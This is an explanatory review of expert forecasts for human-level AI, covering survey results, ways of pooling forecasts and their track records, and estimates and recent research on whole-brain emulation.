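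In the newest round, 1,580 researchers took part in 2024. AI Impacts sums up their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". A shift towards earlier dates would continue the change between 2022 and 2023, when the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years closer after barely moving in the previous six years. The respondents answered before the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026.

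### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) partly to hear from people outside AI research. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys meant to cover the full range of expert and public views. About 60 superforecasters and a large group of Americans answer many of the same questions as the experts. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. Computer scientists made up less than a quarter of the experts, so any optimism that leads people into AI research should have less effect on the panel's median. Some selection surely remains, because everyone on the panel was willing to answer questions about AI every month.

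A standing panel is particularly good for measuring change. If two one-off surveys give different dates, people may have changed their minds, or different people may have answered. The Forecasting Research Institute compared answers from the same 264 experts and superforecasters in summer 2025 and spring 2026. Both times, it asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. New members joining the panel cannot have caused these modest rises.

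In its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. AGI meant a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times what a human would cost.

A professional at the 90th percentile is better than nine in ten colleagues but need not be among the best in the world. The definition is still demanding, because a system would fail if it excelled at law, accounting and programming but was mediocre at teaching, or if its developer had not yet put it on sale.

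The institute also made the panel the judge of whether AGI has arrived. It asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert answered 80%. The institute then asked when this would happen, assuming it would happen. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The 2050 date therefore leaves out the possibility that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying each of the conditional chances by 80% brings that possibility back in:

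| By the end of | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

These figures imply a 50% chance of AGI by the late 2050s. The calculation is rough because the two median answers may come from different experts, but quoting only "2050" overstates the panel's confidence. However, the panellists were forecasting a vote. If they expected their colleagues to take a few years to recognise AGI, they may have thought it would exist before the dates they gave.

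In the same wave, the experts gave an average probability of 35% that by 2040 AI will have had an impact at least as great as agriculture's, which is close to the usual definition of transformative AI. This is higher than the 20% chance of AGI by 2039, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the first is an average and the second comes from medians. Still, many of the experts seem to think that AI could transform society without meeting the institute's definition of AGI, or before most of the panel accepts that it has.

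LEAP has published two further waves, neither of which included a new AGI date. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the ninth wave, held in May and June, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and the tenth, held in June and July, in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. In the tenth wave, panellists considered a rapid-progress scenario in which AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030. Even then, the median expert expected advanced economies to be growing by only 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% in the past two decades.

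### The dispute over LEAP's scenario question

Panellists first saw these scenarios in 2025, when they read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and do years of research in days or weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute then asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. For rapid progress, the experts' average answer was 23%. The institute's full report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, both presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

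In November 2025 a critic objected online that the institute had never asked for a probability. An expected share of future votes can differ from a probability. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 10% chance. They expect half the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and a fifth to choose it even if it doesn't, because people will read the descriptions differently. The expected share of votes is then 10% × 50% plus 90% × 20%, or 23%, more than double the panellist's probability. The share and the probability would be equal if everyone expected the panel to vote unanimously and correctly, but that is a strong assumption for a question with three loosely defined answers.

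The institute accepted the point and corrected both the report and the post. The corrected wording is that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The original answers still can't be turned into probabilities. A blogger writing as titotal, who had discussed the matter with the institute, also published a detailed explanation of the error.

The AGI question avoids this objection. It also relies on the panel's later opinion, but panellists gave the probability of a yes-or-no outcome: whether a majority would agree.

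### Estimates current in late 2026

Public debate in late 2026 often mixed different milestones. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a round-up of revised forecasts, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warns that AIs might take over within six to twelve months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. These forecasts are compatible, and neither is about the events in the surveys.

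The table below lists the main group estimates, with the earliest date first. The forecasts about eight-hour tasks come from LEAP's eighth wave and use a benchmark run by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The benchmark measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured in hours of skilled human work. The 2027 forecast is from the AI Futures Project, a small research group that includes Lifland and colleagues.

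| Group and date of forecast | Milestone | As likely as not by | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI | 2027 (described as "likely" that year) | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2028 | None stated |
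| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | The same | 2030 | None stated |
| LEAP public, April–May 2026 | The same | 2037 | None stated |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AGI, as judged by most of the panel | 2047 | That it happens before 2100 (80% likely) |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task | 2047 | No major disruption to science |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | AGI, as judged by most of the panel | 2050 | That it happens before 2100 (80% likely) |
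| Published AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 2116 | None stated |

Much of the spread in dates comes from asking about different milestones. In the same survey, LEAP's experts gave dates 20 years apart for eight-hour software tasks and for AGI. The researchers' two dates are 69 years apart, although the groups that gave them were chosen at random from the same population. When LEAP's experts and superforecasters forecast the same event, they differed by only two or three years. The public's forecasts differed more, but were still within a decade of both.

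The groups' forecasts differ partly because they concern different milestones, but the groups also disagree about how early AI research will be automated. Rewording the questions would not remove that disagreement. The AI Futures Project expects machines to take over AI research in 2027, well before LEAP's experts expect AGI. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers put their own occupation among the last that machines would master, later than any of the 39 tasks on the list.

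## Combining many answers into one date

Organisers can combine a group's answers into one forecast in several ways. Grace and colleagues draw a probability curve for each respondent and average the curves. For LEAP's AGI question, the Forecasting Research Institute reports the median answer. These methods can produce different dates from the same answers, so two published dates may differ partly because of the method used.

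### Four rules applied to one example

Suppose three forecasters put the chance of human-level AI by 2035 at 10%, 30% and 80%.

The median is the middle answer, 30%. It would stay at 30% whether the highest answer were 35% or 99%, so it doesn't depend on how far the other answers are from the middle one.

The mean, or linear pool, is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of forecasters: (10% + 30% + 80%) ÷ 3 = 40%. You would get the same 40% chance overall if you picked one of the three forecasters at random and believed their forecast.

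To find the geometric mean of the odds, you first convert each probability p to odds of p ÷ (1 − p), so 80% becomes 4, or four to one in favour. You then multiply the odds of all n forecasters together, take the nth root, and convert the result, O, back into a probability with O ÷ (1 + O). Here the odds are 0.111, 0.429 and 4. Their product is 0.190, the cube root of that is 0.575, and 0.575 ÷ 1.575 is about 37%.

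Extremising is an adjustment that analysts make after pooling. It pushes the pooled probability p away from 50%, towards 0% or 100%:

adjusted probability = pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

This is the same as raising the odds to the power a. An exponent of 1 changes nothing, and larger exponents push harder. With an exponent of 2, the example gives:

| Rule | Pooled chance by 2035 | After extremising |
|---|---|---|
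| Median | 30% | 16% |
| Mean | 40% | 31% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 37% | 25% |

Before extremising, the mean and the geometric mean of odds are close, but they differ more when somebody gives an extreme answer. If the most sceptical forecaster said 0.1% instead of 10%, the mean would fall only to 37%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall to 11%. If that forecaster said 0%, the geometric mean of odds would be 0% whatever the other two thought. Analysts usually prevent this by replacing 0% with a small number such as 1%, but then the result depends on the number they choose.

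One extreme answer sometimes deserves this much weight, because a forecaster who says 0.1% may know of an obstacle that the others have missed. But *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the mean, using the example of someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If exactly one of the experts is right, and each is equally likely to be, then 5.5% is the correct answer. The same reasoning applies to forecasts that rest on incompatible assumptions, such as one that assumes present methods will lead to human-level AI and another that assumes only a new discovery will.

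### Shared and private evidence

Extremising can produce a probability lower or higher than any forecaster's, which seems hard to justify. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, offer two arguments for it. One is that near the ends of the scale, random errors pull the mean, but not the median, towards 50%. If the best possible estimate is 99%, for example, a forecaster can err upwards by only one percentage point but downwards by many.

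Their other argument applies to the median too. Sensible forecasters avoid extreme answers because they know they lack some of the available information. Suppose three people start at 50%, and each finds a different piece of evidence that multiplies the odds by 1.5, taking them to 60%. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all give 60%, but someone who had all three pieces would multiply the odds by 1.5 three times and reach 77%. If the three people had all read the same report, 60% would be right. The correct exponent for the combined odds in this example is therefore 3 if the evidence is entirely private and 1 if it is entirely shared.

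Satopää and Ungar (2015) show that weighted averages in general do not pool the forecasters' separate information. Their result covers forecasts of quantities as well as probabilities, so averaging dates does not avoid the problem.

Employees of AI companies have seen unreleased models, but most people who forecast AI timelines rely on the same papers, benchmark results and public demonstrations. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) found that forecasters of political events had less private information to combine when the event was further off. It suggests giving long-range forecasters relevant base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before, and then averaging their answers. This advice is hard to apply to AI timelines because the study's longest horizons were about 60 days and there is no base rate for the arrival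 of human-level AI.

Extremising a whole timeline also shrinks the chances of an early or a late arrival, while the median date stays the same because the formula leaves a probability of 50% unchanged. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, the 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 would become about 1% with an exponent of 2. A government that thought a one-in-ten chance worth preparing for might ignore one in a hundred, even though no researcher had changed their mind. Such a large adjustment needs good evidence that the group was underconfident about this kind of question, and no such evidence exists.

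### From individual years to a group date

Many organisers ask for years, and averaging those years can be very misleading. Suppose five people give their median dates as 2030, 2035, 2045, 2080 and the year 10,000. The mean is 3638. If the last person had written 3000 instead, the mean would be 2238, although that person probably meant "not for a very long time" in both cases. If they had written "never", the organiser could not include that answer in the mean, and leaving it out would give about 2048, so the most sceptical of the three answers would lead to the earliest date.

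Asking more people does not necessarily make an average forecast more reliable. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) reports that errors in experts' single-number forecasts appear to have very fat tails, so enormous errors are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. The average of such forecasts may never approach a stable value as more people answer, and in the worst cases the mean of a thousand answers is no steadier than one person's answer.

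The median of the five answers is 2045 in all three versions, as long as the organiser counts "never" as later than any year. Leaving out the person who answered "never" would move the median to 2040. If more than half the group answers "never", there is no median date, and the organiser should report that rather than calculate a date from the minority who gave one.

Taking the median of everyone's 50% dates discards the rest of each person's forecast. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. To use all three points, the researchers fitted a gamma distribution, which can start at the present and have a long tail of late dates, to each person's answers. They then took the mean of these curves at each year. The group's 50% date is the year when this average curve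 reaches 50%.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually passes near the three points rather than exactly through them. It also always approaches 100%, so it cannot represent a belief that HLMI has a 20% chance of never arriving. An analyst could allow for this by asking separately for the chance of "never" and, in this example, making the person's curve level off at 80%.

The rule for combining the curves may matter less than these difficulties suggest. While updating a review of AI timelines, Atkinson fitted gamma curves to one group's AGI forecasts but pooled them with the geometric mean of odds. The results, including a median date of 2043, were similar to the group's original ones.

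The combined date depends on whether analysts average probabilities or dates. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of one expert who is 90% sure that a quantity is between 0 and 1 and another who is 90% sure that it is between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities gives a wide distribution that covers both ranges.

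Cooke and colleagues tested this on 49 studies in which 530 experts had estimated quantities from their own fields that the analysts could check. Averaging the experts' median estimates produced typical errors 1.46 times as large as those from averaging their full distributions and taking the median of the result. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, while the median of the averaged distributions was close to the true number, 200. We can't tell from this comparison how well the median of the experts' medians, which many AI surveys use, would have done.

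### Dates that assume the event will happen

A conditional date can be much earlier than an unconditional one from the same forecast. LEAP's date of 2050 for AGI assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%.

The experts' unconditional median date is the year in which the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 80% × 62.5% is 50%. The experts gave conditional chances of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and 62.5% is halfway between. If the probability is spread evenly over those 15 years, the date falls between 2057 and 2058. It would be slightly earlier if more of the probability lay near 2050. A forecaster who puts the chance of AGI this century at 40% has no unconditional median date before 2100, even if their conditional median date is 2035.

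Multiplying the two chances is exact for one person but not for a group's medians. Suppose three experts give AGI a 95%, 80% and 50% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 20%, 90% and 50% chance, respectively, of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' overall chances are 19%, 72% and 25`%`, so their median is 25%. If the same answers were paired differently, the median could be above 40%. An analyst who has the individual answers should multiply each person's two numbers first and then pool the results.

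### How the rules performed on resolved questions

The best tests come from shorter-range questions. The Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of people to forecast world events in tournaments sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community. Baron and colleagues used forecasts from its first year, in which 1,973 people took part, and analysed 80 questions with two possible answers. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, so lower scores are better. For each group and rule, they also looked for the exponent that gave the best score:

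| Forecasters and rule | Score without extremising | Best exponent | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts, mean | 0.187 | 2.43 | 0.148 |
| Self-rated experts, median | 0.176 | 1.78 | 0.160 |
| Others, mean | 0.196 | 3.08 | 0.139 |
| Others, median | 0.184 | 2.34 | 0.153 |

Extremising helped in every case, but it helped the experts less, which fits the theory that they had less missing information to allow for. These figures overstate the benefit, though, because Baron and colleagues chose the exponents using the same questions on which they scored them. They also left out a question that seemed misleading, where the mean forecast was on the wrong side of 50%, and extremising does the most harm on such questions.

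*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) compares ways to combine probability forecasts, using predictions of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. Its rule, which works with log odds and has one adjustable number, did better than several common alternatives.

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, provides a larger set of questions. An online analysis of 847 of its resolved yes-or-no questions gave these Brier scores:

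| Rule | All forecasts count equally | Recent forecasts count more |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| The same, extremised with an exponent of 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.115 |

Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the scores more than any change to the rule for combining forecasts. Extremising made almost no difference here, and it did worse on a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. Its value also depended on the period, because Metaculus forecasters were clearly underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards. On more recent questions, an exponent of 2.5 was too strong and 1.5 gave the best results. An analyst therefore needs a group's past results to choose the exponent, but no such results exist for forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive.

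Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues help explain why the results differ between groups. In their analysis of the Good Judgment Project, averaging untrained people's forecasts improved the Brier score by about 0.05. Cancelling random errors improved it by 0.07, but the pull towards 50% and the loss of private information worsened it by 0.02. They also tested a more elaborate rule that usually makes the average more extreme to allow for private information. It did well with people who had worked alone, but when nearly everyone came from the same team, it did worse than a simple average on a stretched probability scale. For superforecasters, who also worked together, the differences between the rules were small and not statistically significant. Groups that discuss AI timelines at length probably resemble the teams more than the people who worked alone, which is another reason not to extremise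 their answers.

### Giving more weight to accurate people

Equal weighting gives the best forecaster in a group the same weight as the worst. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes the best-known alternative, Roger Cooke's "classical model". Besides the questions of interest, experts answer calibration questions from their own field. They don't know the answers to these, but the analyst does or soon will. For each quantity, the experts give a median and a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value.

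The analyst then scores each expert on statistical accuracy and informativeness. Statistical accuracy measures how plausible the expert's hits and misses would be if each range had its stated chance of containing the answer. An expert whose 90% ranges miss seven answers out of ten scores very badly. Informativeness rewards narrow ranges, so an expert can't do well by answering "between zero and a billion" every time. Each expert's weight depends on the product of the two scores, and experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a threshold usually get no weight.

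To test the method fairly, analysts set the weights using some of the calibration questions and score the combined forecast on the rest. Colson and Cooke found that performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, and Cooke and colleagues later raised the count to 42 of 49. The weighted forecasts were much more informative but slightly less statistically accurate. Cooke and colleagues also checked whether the good experts had just been lucky by randomly shuffling answers among each panel's members. The differences between experts were almost never as large in the shuffled panels as in the real ones.

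Other researchers have been more skeptical. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 earlier studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but none when they extended the analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that these tests, which removed one calibration question at a time, were biased against weighting. Removing a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight, and the test then uses the higher weight to predict that same question. The objection is sound, though Cooke invented the method.

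A simpler approach is to use only the best forecasters' answers. According to *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, a 2014 study of 90 data sets found that this select group was only slightly more accurate than the whole crowd. Metaculus used to publish its own forecast, which gave more weight to people with good records. That forecast scored 0.110 on 722 of the resolved questions, better than any rule in the table, but its advantage later disappeared.

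Suitable calibration questions are hard to find for AI timelines. An organiser could use questions about next year's benchmark results, but people who predict those well may have no special insight into 2050. Performance weights also make less difference when the good forecasters agree with everyone else. LEAP's superforecasters, chosen for their past accuracy, and its experts gave AGI dates only three years apart. The combined median would lie between those dates whatever weights an organiser gave the two groups' typical timelines.

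### When one number is not enough

A single date is a fair summary when most answers are close to it. Otherwise, the organiser should publish the spread as well. LEAP's experts, for example, differed widely on what share of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered by AI. The top quarter expected 50%, while the bottom quarter expected 10% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). A company planning its research budget would learn more from those two figures than from the median.

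Some groups divide into two camps. Suppose five people give dates between 2028 and 2032 and five give dates between 2065 and 2075. The usual median, halfway between the two middle answers, is about 2048, a year that nobody in the group thinks likely. If one person changed camps, the median would jump to about 2032 or 2065. A separate date for each camp, along with the number of people in it, would describe this group much better.

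An organiser cannot always easily tell whether a panel has two camps or just a wide range of opinion. At DIMACS's *Workshop on The Science of Expert Opinion* (2011), William Batchelder described a statistical model that tests whether a panel's yes-or-no answers fit one shared set of beliefs or two or more. An organiser can also look for a reason for the split. Grace and colleagues' HLMI date of 2047 combines about 2040, from the form that asked for years, with about 2057, from the form that asked for probabilities. The 2073 date from merging the questions about tasks and occupations is even harder to interpret, because it falls between two dates decades apart. When an organiser knows the cause of a split, it is better to report the parts separately.

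Published error bars do not always show how much people disagree. The band around Grace and colleagues' average curve measures uncertainty about the average researcher's view. It was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 only because more people had answered, and individual forecasts had not moved closer together. Even a group that does agree may not be accurate. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) draws on data from expert panels whose answers analysts could check, and it reports that agreement among the experts did not predict how well a panel performed.

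## Estimating a date for whole-brain emulation

AI surveys mostly ask people when a milestone will be reached. Emulation allows another approach, because researchers already know roughly which steps it requires. A forecaster can estimate when each step will be possible and take the latest date as the estimate for emulation. Most of the numbers are still expert guesses, even though the result looks more rigorous than a poll.

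### The parts of the problem

Sandberg and Bostrom divided the work into three parts: scanning a whole brain, interpreting the scan and running the resulting model. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) adds a simulated body and environment, which Sandberg and Bostrom expected to need only a tiny fraction of the computing power.

All three parts depend on how much biological detail the model must include. An emulator of an old computer can reproduce the machine's logic and ignore its electric currents, because small variations in the currents don't change the results. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that the brain also has a level below which the details don't matter. If it has no such level, emulation is infeasible. If the level is very low, emulation may need more computing power than anyone could build.

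### The 2007 poll on biological detail

The roadmap distinguishes 11 levels of detail, adapted from a scheme that John Fiala presented at the 2007 Oxford workshop. Level 1 represents the mind as a set of software modules, and level 11 includes quantum interactions between molecules. The table shows some of the levels in between, with the computing power each would need to run a human brain at normal speed:

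| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Year when $1 million buys enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008–2023 |
| 4 | Individual neurons and when each one fires | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| 5 | Voltages and ion channels in small compartments of each neuron | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| 6 | The same, plus concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
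| 8 | The same, plus proteins and the states they are in | 10²⁷ | 2052–2100 |
| 10 | Every molecule | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |

The level 5 figure, for example, comes from multiplying 10¹⁵ compartments by 1,000 operations per step and 10,000 steps per second. The earlier year in each range is based on computing power per dollar growing tenfold every 3.7 years, as it had for supercomputers, and the later year is based on tenfold growth every 6.4 years, as for ordinary computers. A project with $1 billion could start 11 to 19 years sooner.

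Sandberg and Bostrom took an informal poll at the workshop on which level an emulation would need. The consensus seemed to be levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more hopeful about simpler models, and two thought that early emulations might need parts of levels 8 and 9. The roadmap doesn't give the number of votes, but its acknowledgments list only 13 participants, so the four dissenters may have been almost a third of the group. Several of the 13 were philosophers and one was an economist.

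The consensus still left a wide range of possible dates. Level 6 needs ten million times as much computing power as level 4, which puts the date 25 years later on the faster trend and 45 years later on the slower one. No experiment had shown which level was right, so the poll recorded informed opinion. The best-known calculation of an emulation date nevertheless used it as an input.

### Sandberg's model, step by step

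Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, used a computer to generate 100,000 possible futures and counted how many had produced an emulation by each year. In each run, the program did the following:

1. It drew a level of detail at random, usually within about one level of detailed electrophysiology (level 5), and looked up the computing power that level requires.
2. It drew a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
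3. It drew a random sample from historical data on computing costs and fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. The hardware date was the year when the budget would buy enough computing power.
4. It drew a year within the next 30 for the start of serious, industrial-scale research on scanning.
5. It drew the time that scanning would take after that start, typically about ten years.
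6. It drew the time that neuroscientists would need to turn scans into working models. This draw had a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years.
7. It took the latest of the hardware, scanning and neuroscience dates as the date of the first emulation.

Suppose that in one run the hardware is ready in 2051. Research on scanning and neuroscience starts in 2027. Scanning takes 11 years and is ready in 2038, while neuroscience takes 34 years and is ready in 2061. The run's emulation date is 2061, when the last of the three is ready, so faster computers would not have changed it.

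Emulation has to wait for its slowest component, so its overall date is later than the dates for the individual components might suggest. If three independent technologies each had a 50% chance of being ready by 2050, the chance of having all three by then would be only 12.5%. The effect is somewhat weaker in Sandberg's model because scanning and neuroscience share a starting date, so they tend to be early or late together.

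The median date was 2064. A quarter of the dates fell before 2053 and a quarter after 2080, and 2.4% fell before 2040. These figures leave out the 20% of runs in which computing power levelled off too soon for emulation ever to arrive. Counting those runs as "never" would move the median to about 2072. Sandberg also assumed that neuroscientists can work out how to interpret a scan, and did not estimate the chance that they can't.

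### How much of the model is guesswork

Of the model's inputs, only the history of computing costs came from measurements. The level of detail came from the workshop consensus. Sandberg chose the range of budgets, the 30-year window for starting research and the time that neuroscience would take. The ten years for scanning came from a comparison with the effort to map the human genome. Sandberg acknowledged that the model mostly combines "the author's own guesses", but argued that it at least lets other people see how changing those guesses affects the result. Running the model 100,000 times averages out the randomness of individual draws, but doesn't correct a bad guess about neuroscience.

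Even the part based on data turned out to be fragile. Sandberg repeated the calculation with other data and with an exponential curve, which never levels off:

| Computing data and curve | Runs that never reach emulation | 25% of dates before | Median date | 75% of dates before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version, S-shaped curve | 20% | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 |
| Older data, S-shaped curve | 51% | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 |
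| Exponential curve | None | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 |

The older data came from the first version of the paper. The economist Robin Hanson objected to that version in *Computing cost floor soon* on Overcoming Bias, because its curve made the cost of computing approach a permanent floor by about 2040. More than half the runs therefore failed, so that version has no median date if failed runs count as "never". The exponential curve removes the floor but gives a much later date, because it follows the slow long-run trend and misses the faster progress after 2000. Sandberg concluded that such changes don't alter the results drastically. That is true of the general conclusion that emulation could go from very unlikely to likely within a few decades, but choosing between two plausible curves moved the median date by 51 years.

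In the main version of the model, hardware was the last part to be ready in 56% of the successful runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. If hardware comes last, researchers will probably emulate small animals first, and everyone will have years of warning. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could arrive suddenly, when computers are already powerful enough to run a great many emulations at once.

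### Computers are ahead of the data

Zanichelli and colleagues found in 2025 that a shortage of data about real neurons was a more fundamental limit than computing power or money for scanning facilities, which the roadmap had expected to be the most likely obstacles.

The roadmap's computing forecasts have held up fairly well. *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by Schons, the 2025 report's project lead, estimates that a human brain made of very simple neurons would need about 20,000 graphics processors. At $40,000 each, these would cost $800 million. The roadmap's slower trend predicted that $1 billion would buy a level 4 machine by 2023. The roadmap was less accurate about hardware bottlenecks. Sandberg and Bostrom worried more about processing speed than memory, but today's large simulations spend much of their time moving data.

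A simulation can have as many neurons as a human brain without reproducing the brain's wiring. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on about 14,000 processors. They simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of normal speed. According to Schons, the researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of the connections it should have. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a simulator for 100 trillion connections, about twice as many as the Fudan model had, but putting those connections in the right places would still require a detailed brain scan.

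Mapping neurons has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it cost about $16,500 per neuron in the first complete map of a worm's nervous system, published in 1986, and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, the neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion to map. Mammalian neurons are also larger and more branched, and Schons puts the cost of checking a rodent neuron for errors at about $1,000. Mapping a whole human brain for $1 billion would mean cutting the total cost to about one cent per neuron.

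Schons expects much of that fall to come from automation. A Google program called PATHFINDER, which traces neurons through stacks of images, has cut human checking by a factor of about 80. Another technique swells brain tissue until the connections are visible under ordinary light microscopes, and coloured labels can then help software tell neurons apart. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a complete mouse map would take up to 17 years and that checking alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million could be enough. Multiplying that cost by a thousand, roughly the ratio of human to mouse brain size, gives $100 billion for a first human map.

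Recording living neurons is harder. A scan shows which neurons connect, but to learn how they respond, researchers usually have to record them while they are active. The best methods can follow about a million mouse neurons, measuring each 20 times per second. Schons estimates that a full recording of a mouse brain would need 200 measurements per second from all 70 million neurons, or about 700 times as much data. A human brain would need over a thousand times more than that. Technicians can slice a dead brain and scan it for years, but they can't reach deep into a living one without damaging it. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect recordings of whole mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult, and suggest using small animals to learn how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure.

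The next table combines their findings with figures from Schons and from Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*:

| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Wiring map | Best recording | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300, including the rest of the nervous system | About ten complete maps | Half the neurons, for a few minutes | Reproduce some basic behaviour |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, checking under way | About 80% of the brain | Reproduce particular reflexes |
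| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete in both sexes | Tens of thousands of neurons | Predict responses in feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex | About 1% of neurons | Detailed models of small regions |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, mostly unchecked | Tiny samples in hospital patients | Full-sized, but with estimated wiring |

The roundworm is the most discouraging case. Researchers have had its wiring diagram for 40 years, and any laptop could run simple models of its 300 neurons, yet nobody has emulated it. Part of the reason is that the worm's movement makes recording difficult, so researchers can record less than a third of its neurons while it crawls freely.

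These findings would make Sandberg's main estimate later. In the model, industrial scanning aimed at a whole human brain started between 2014 and 2044. It has not begun yet, so about four in ten of the model's starting dates have already passed. Dropping them makes the average start about six years later, and the scanning and neuroscience dates move with it. The median emulation date would move by less, because hardware was the last part to arrive in more than half the runs.

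### Fly and mouse work in 2026

In March 2026 the head of Eon Systems, an American start-up, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Its video showed a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding beside an image of a brain. According to Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, events in a virtual world activated sensory neurons in an existing model of the fly's brain. Every 15 milliseconds, the software read a few hand-picked output neurons and turned their activity into commands such as "walk forward" or "groom". A separate program, already able to produce these movements, then moved the body.

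A few simple rules, such as "if there is dust, groom", could have produced much the same video. Eon conceded in a blog post that it had chosen some links between brain and body "somewhat arbitrarily". Its demonstration therefore couldn't show how much the wiring contributed.

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) later tested this in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They built a network of 172,433 neurons from a map of one female fly and placed it, untrained, in a simulated body. The virtual fly navigated around obstacles to 95% of the odour sources. It reached only 18% when they shuffled the connections while keeping the number per neuron, and 2% when they replayed the original leg commands with its senses switched off. Its success therefore depended on both the measured wiring and sensory feedback.

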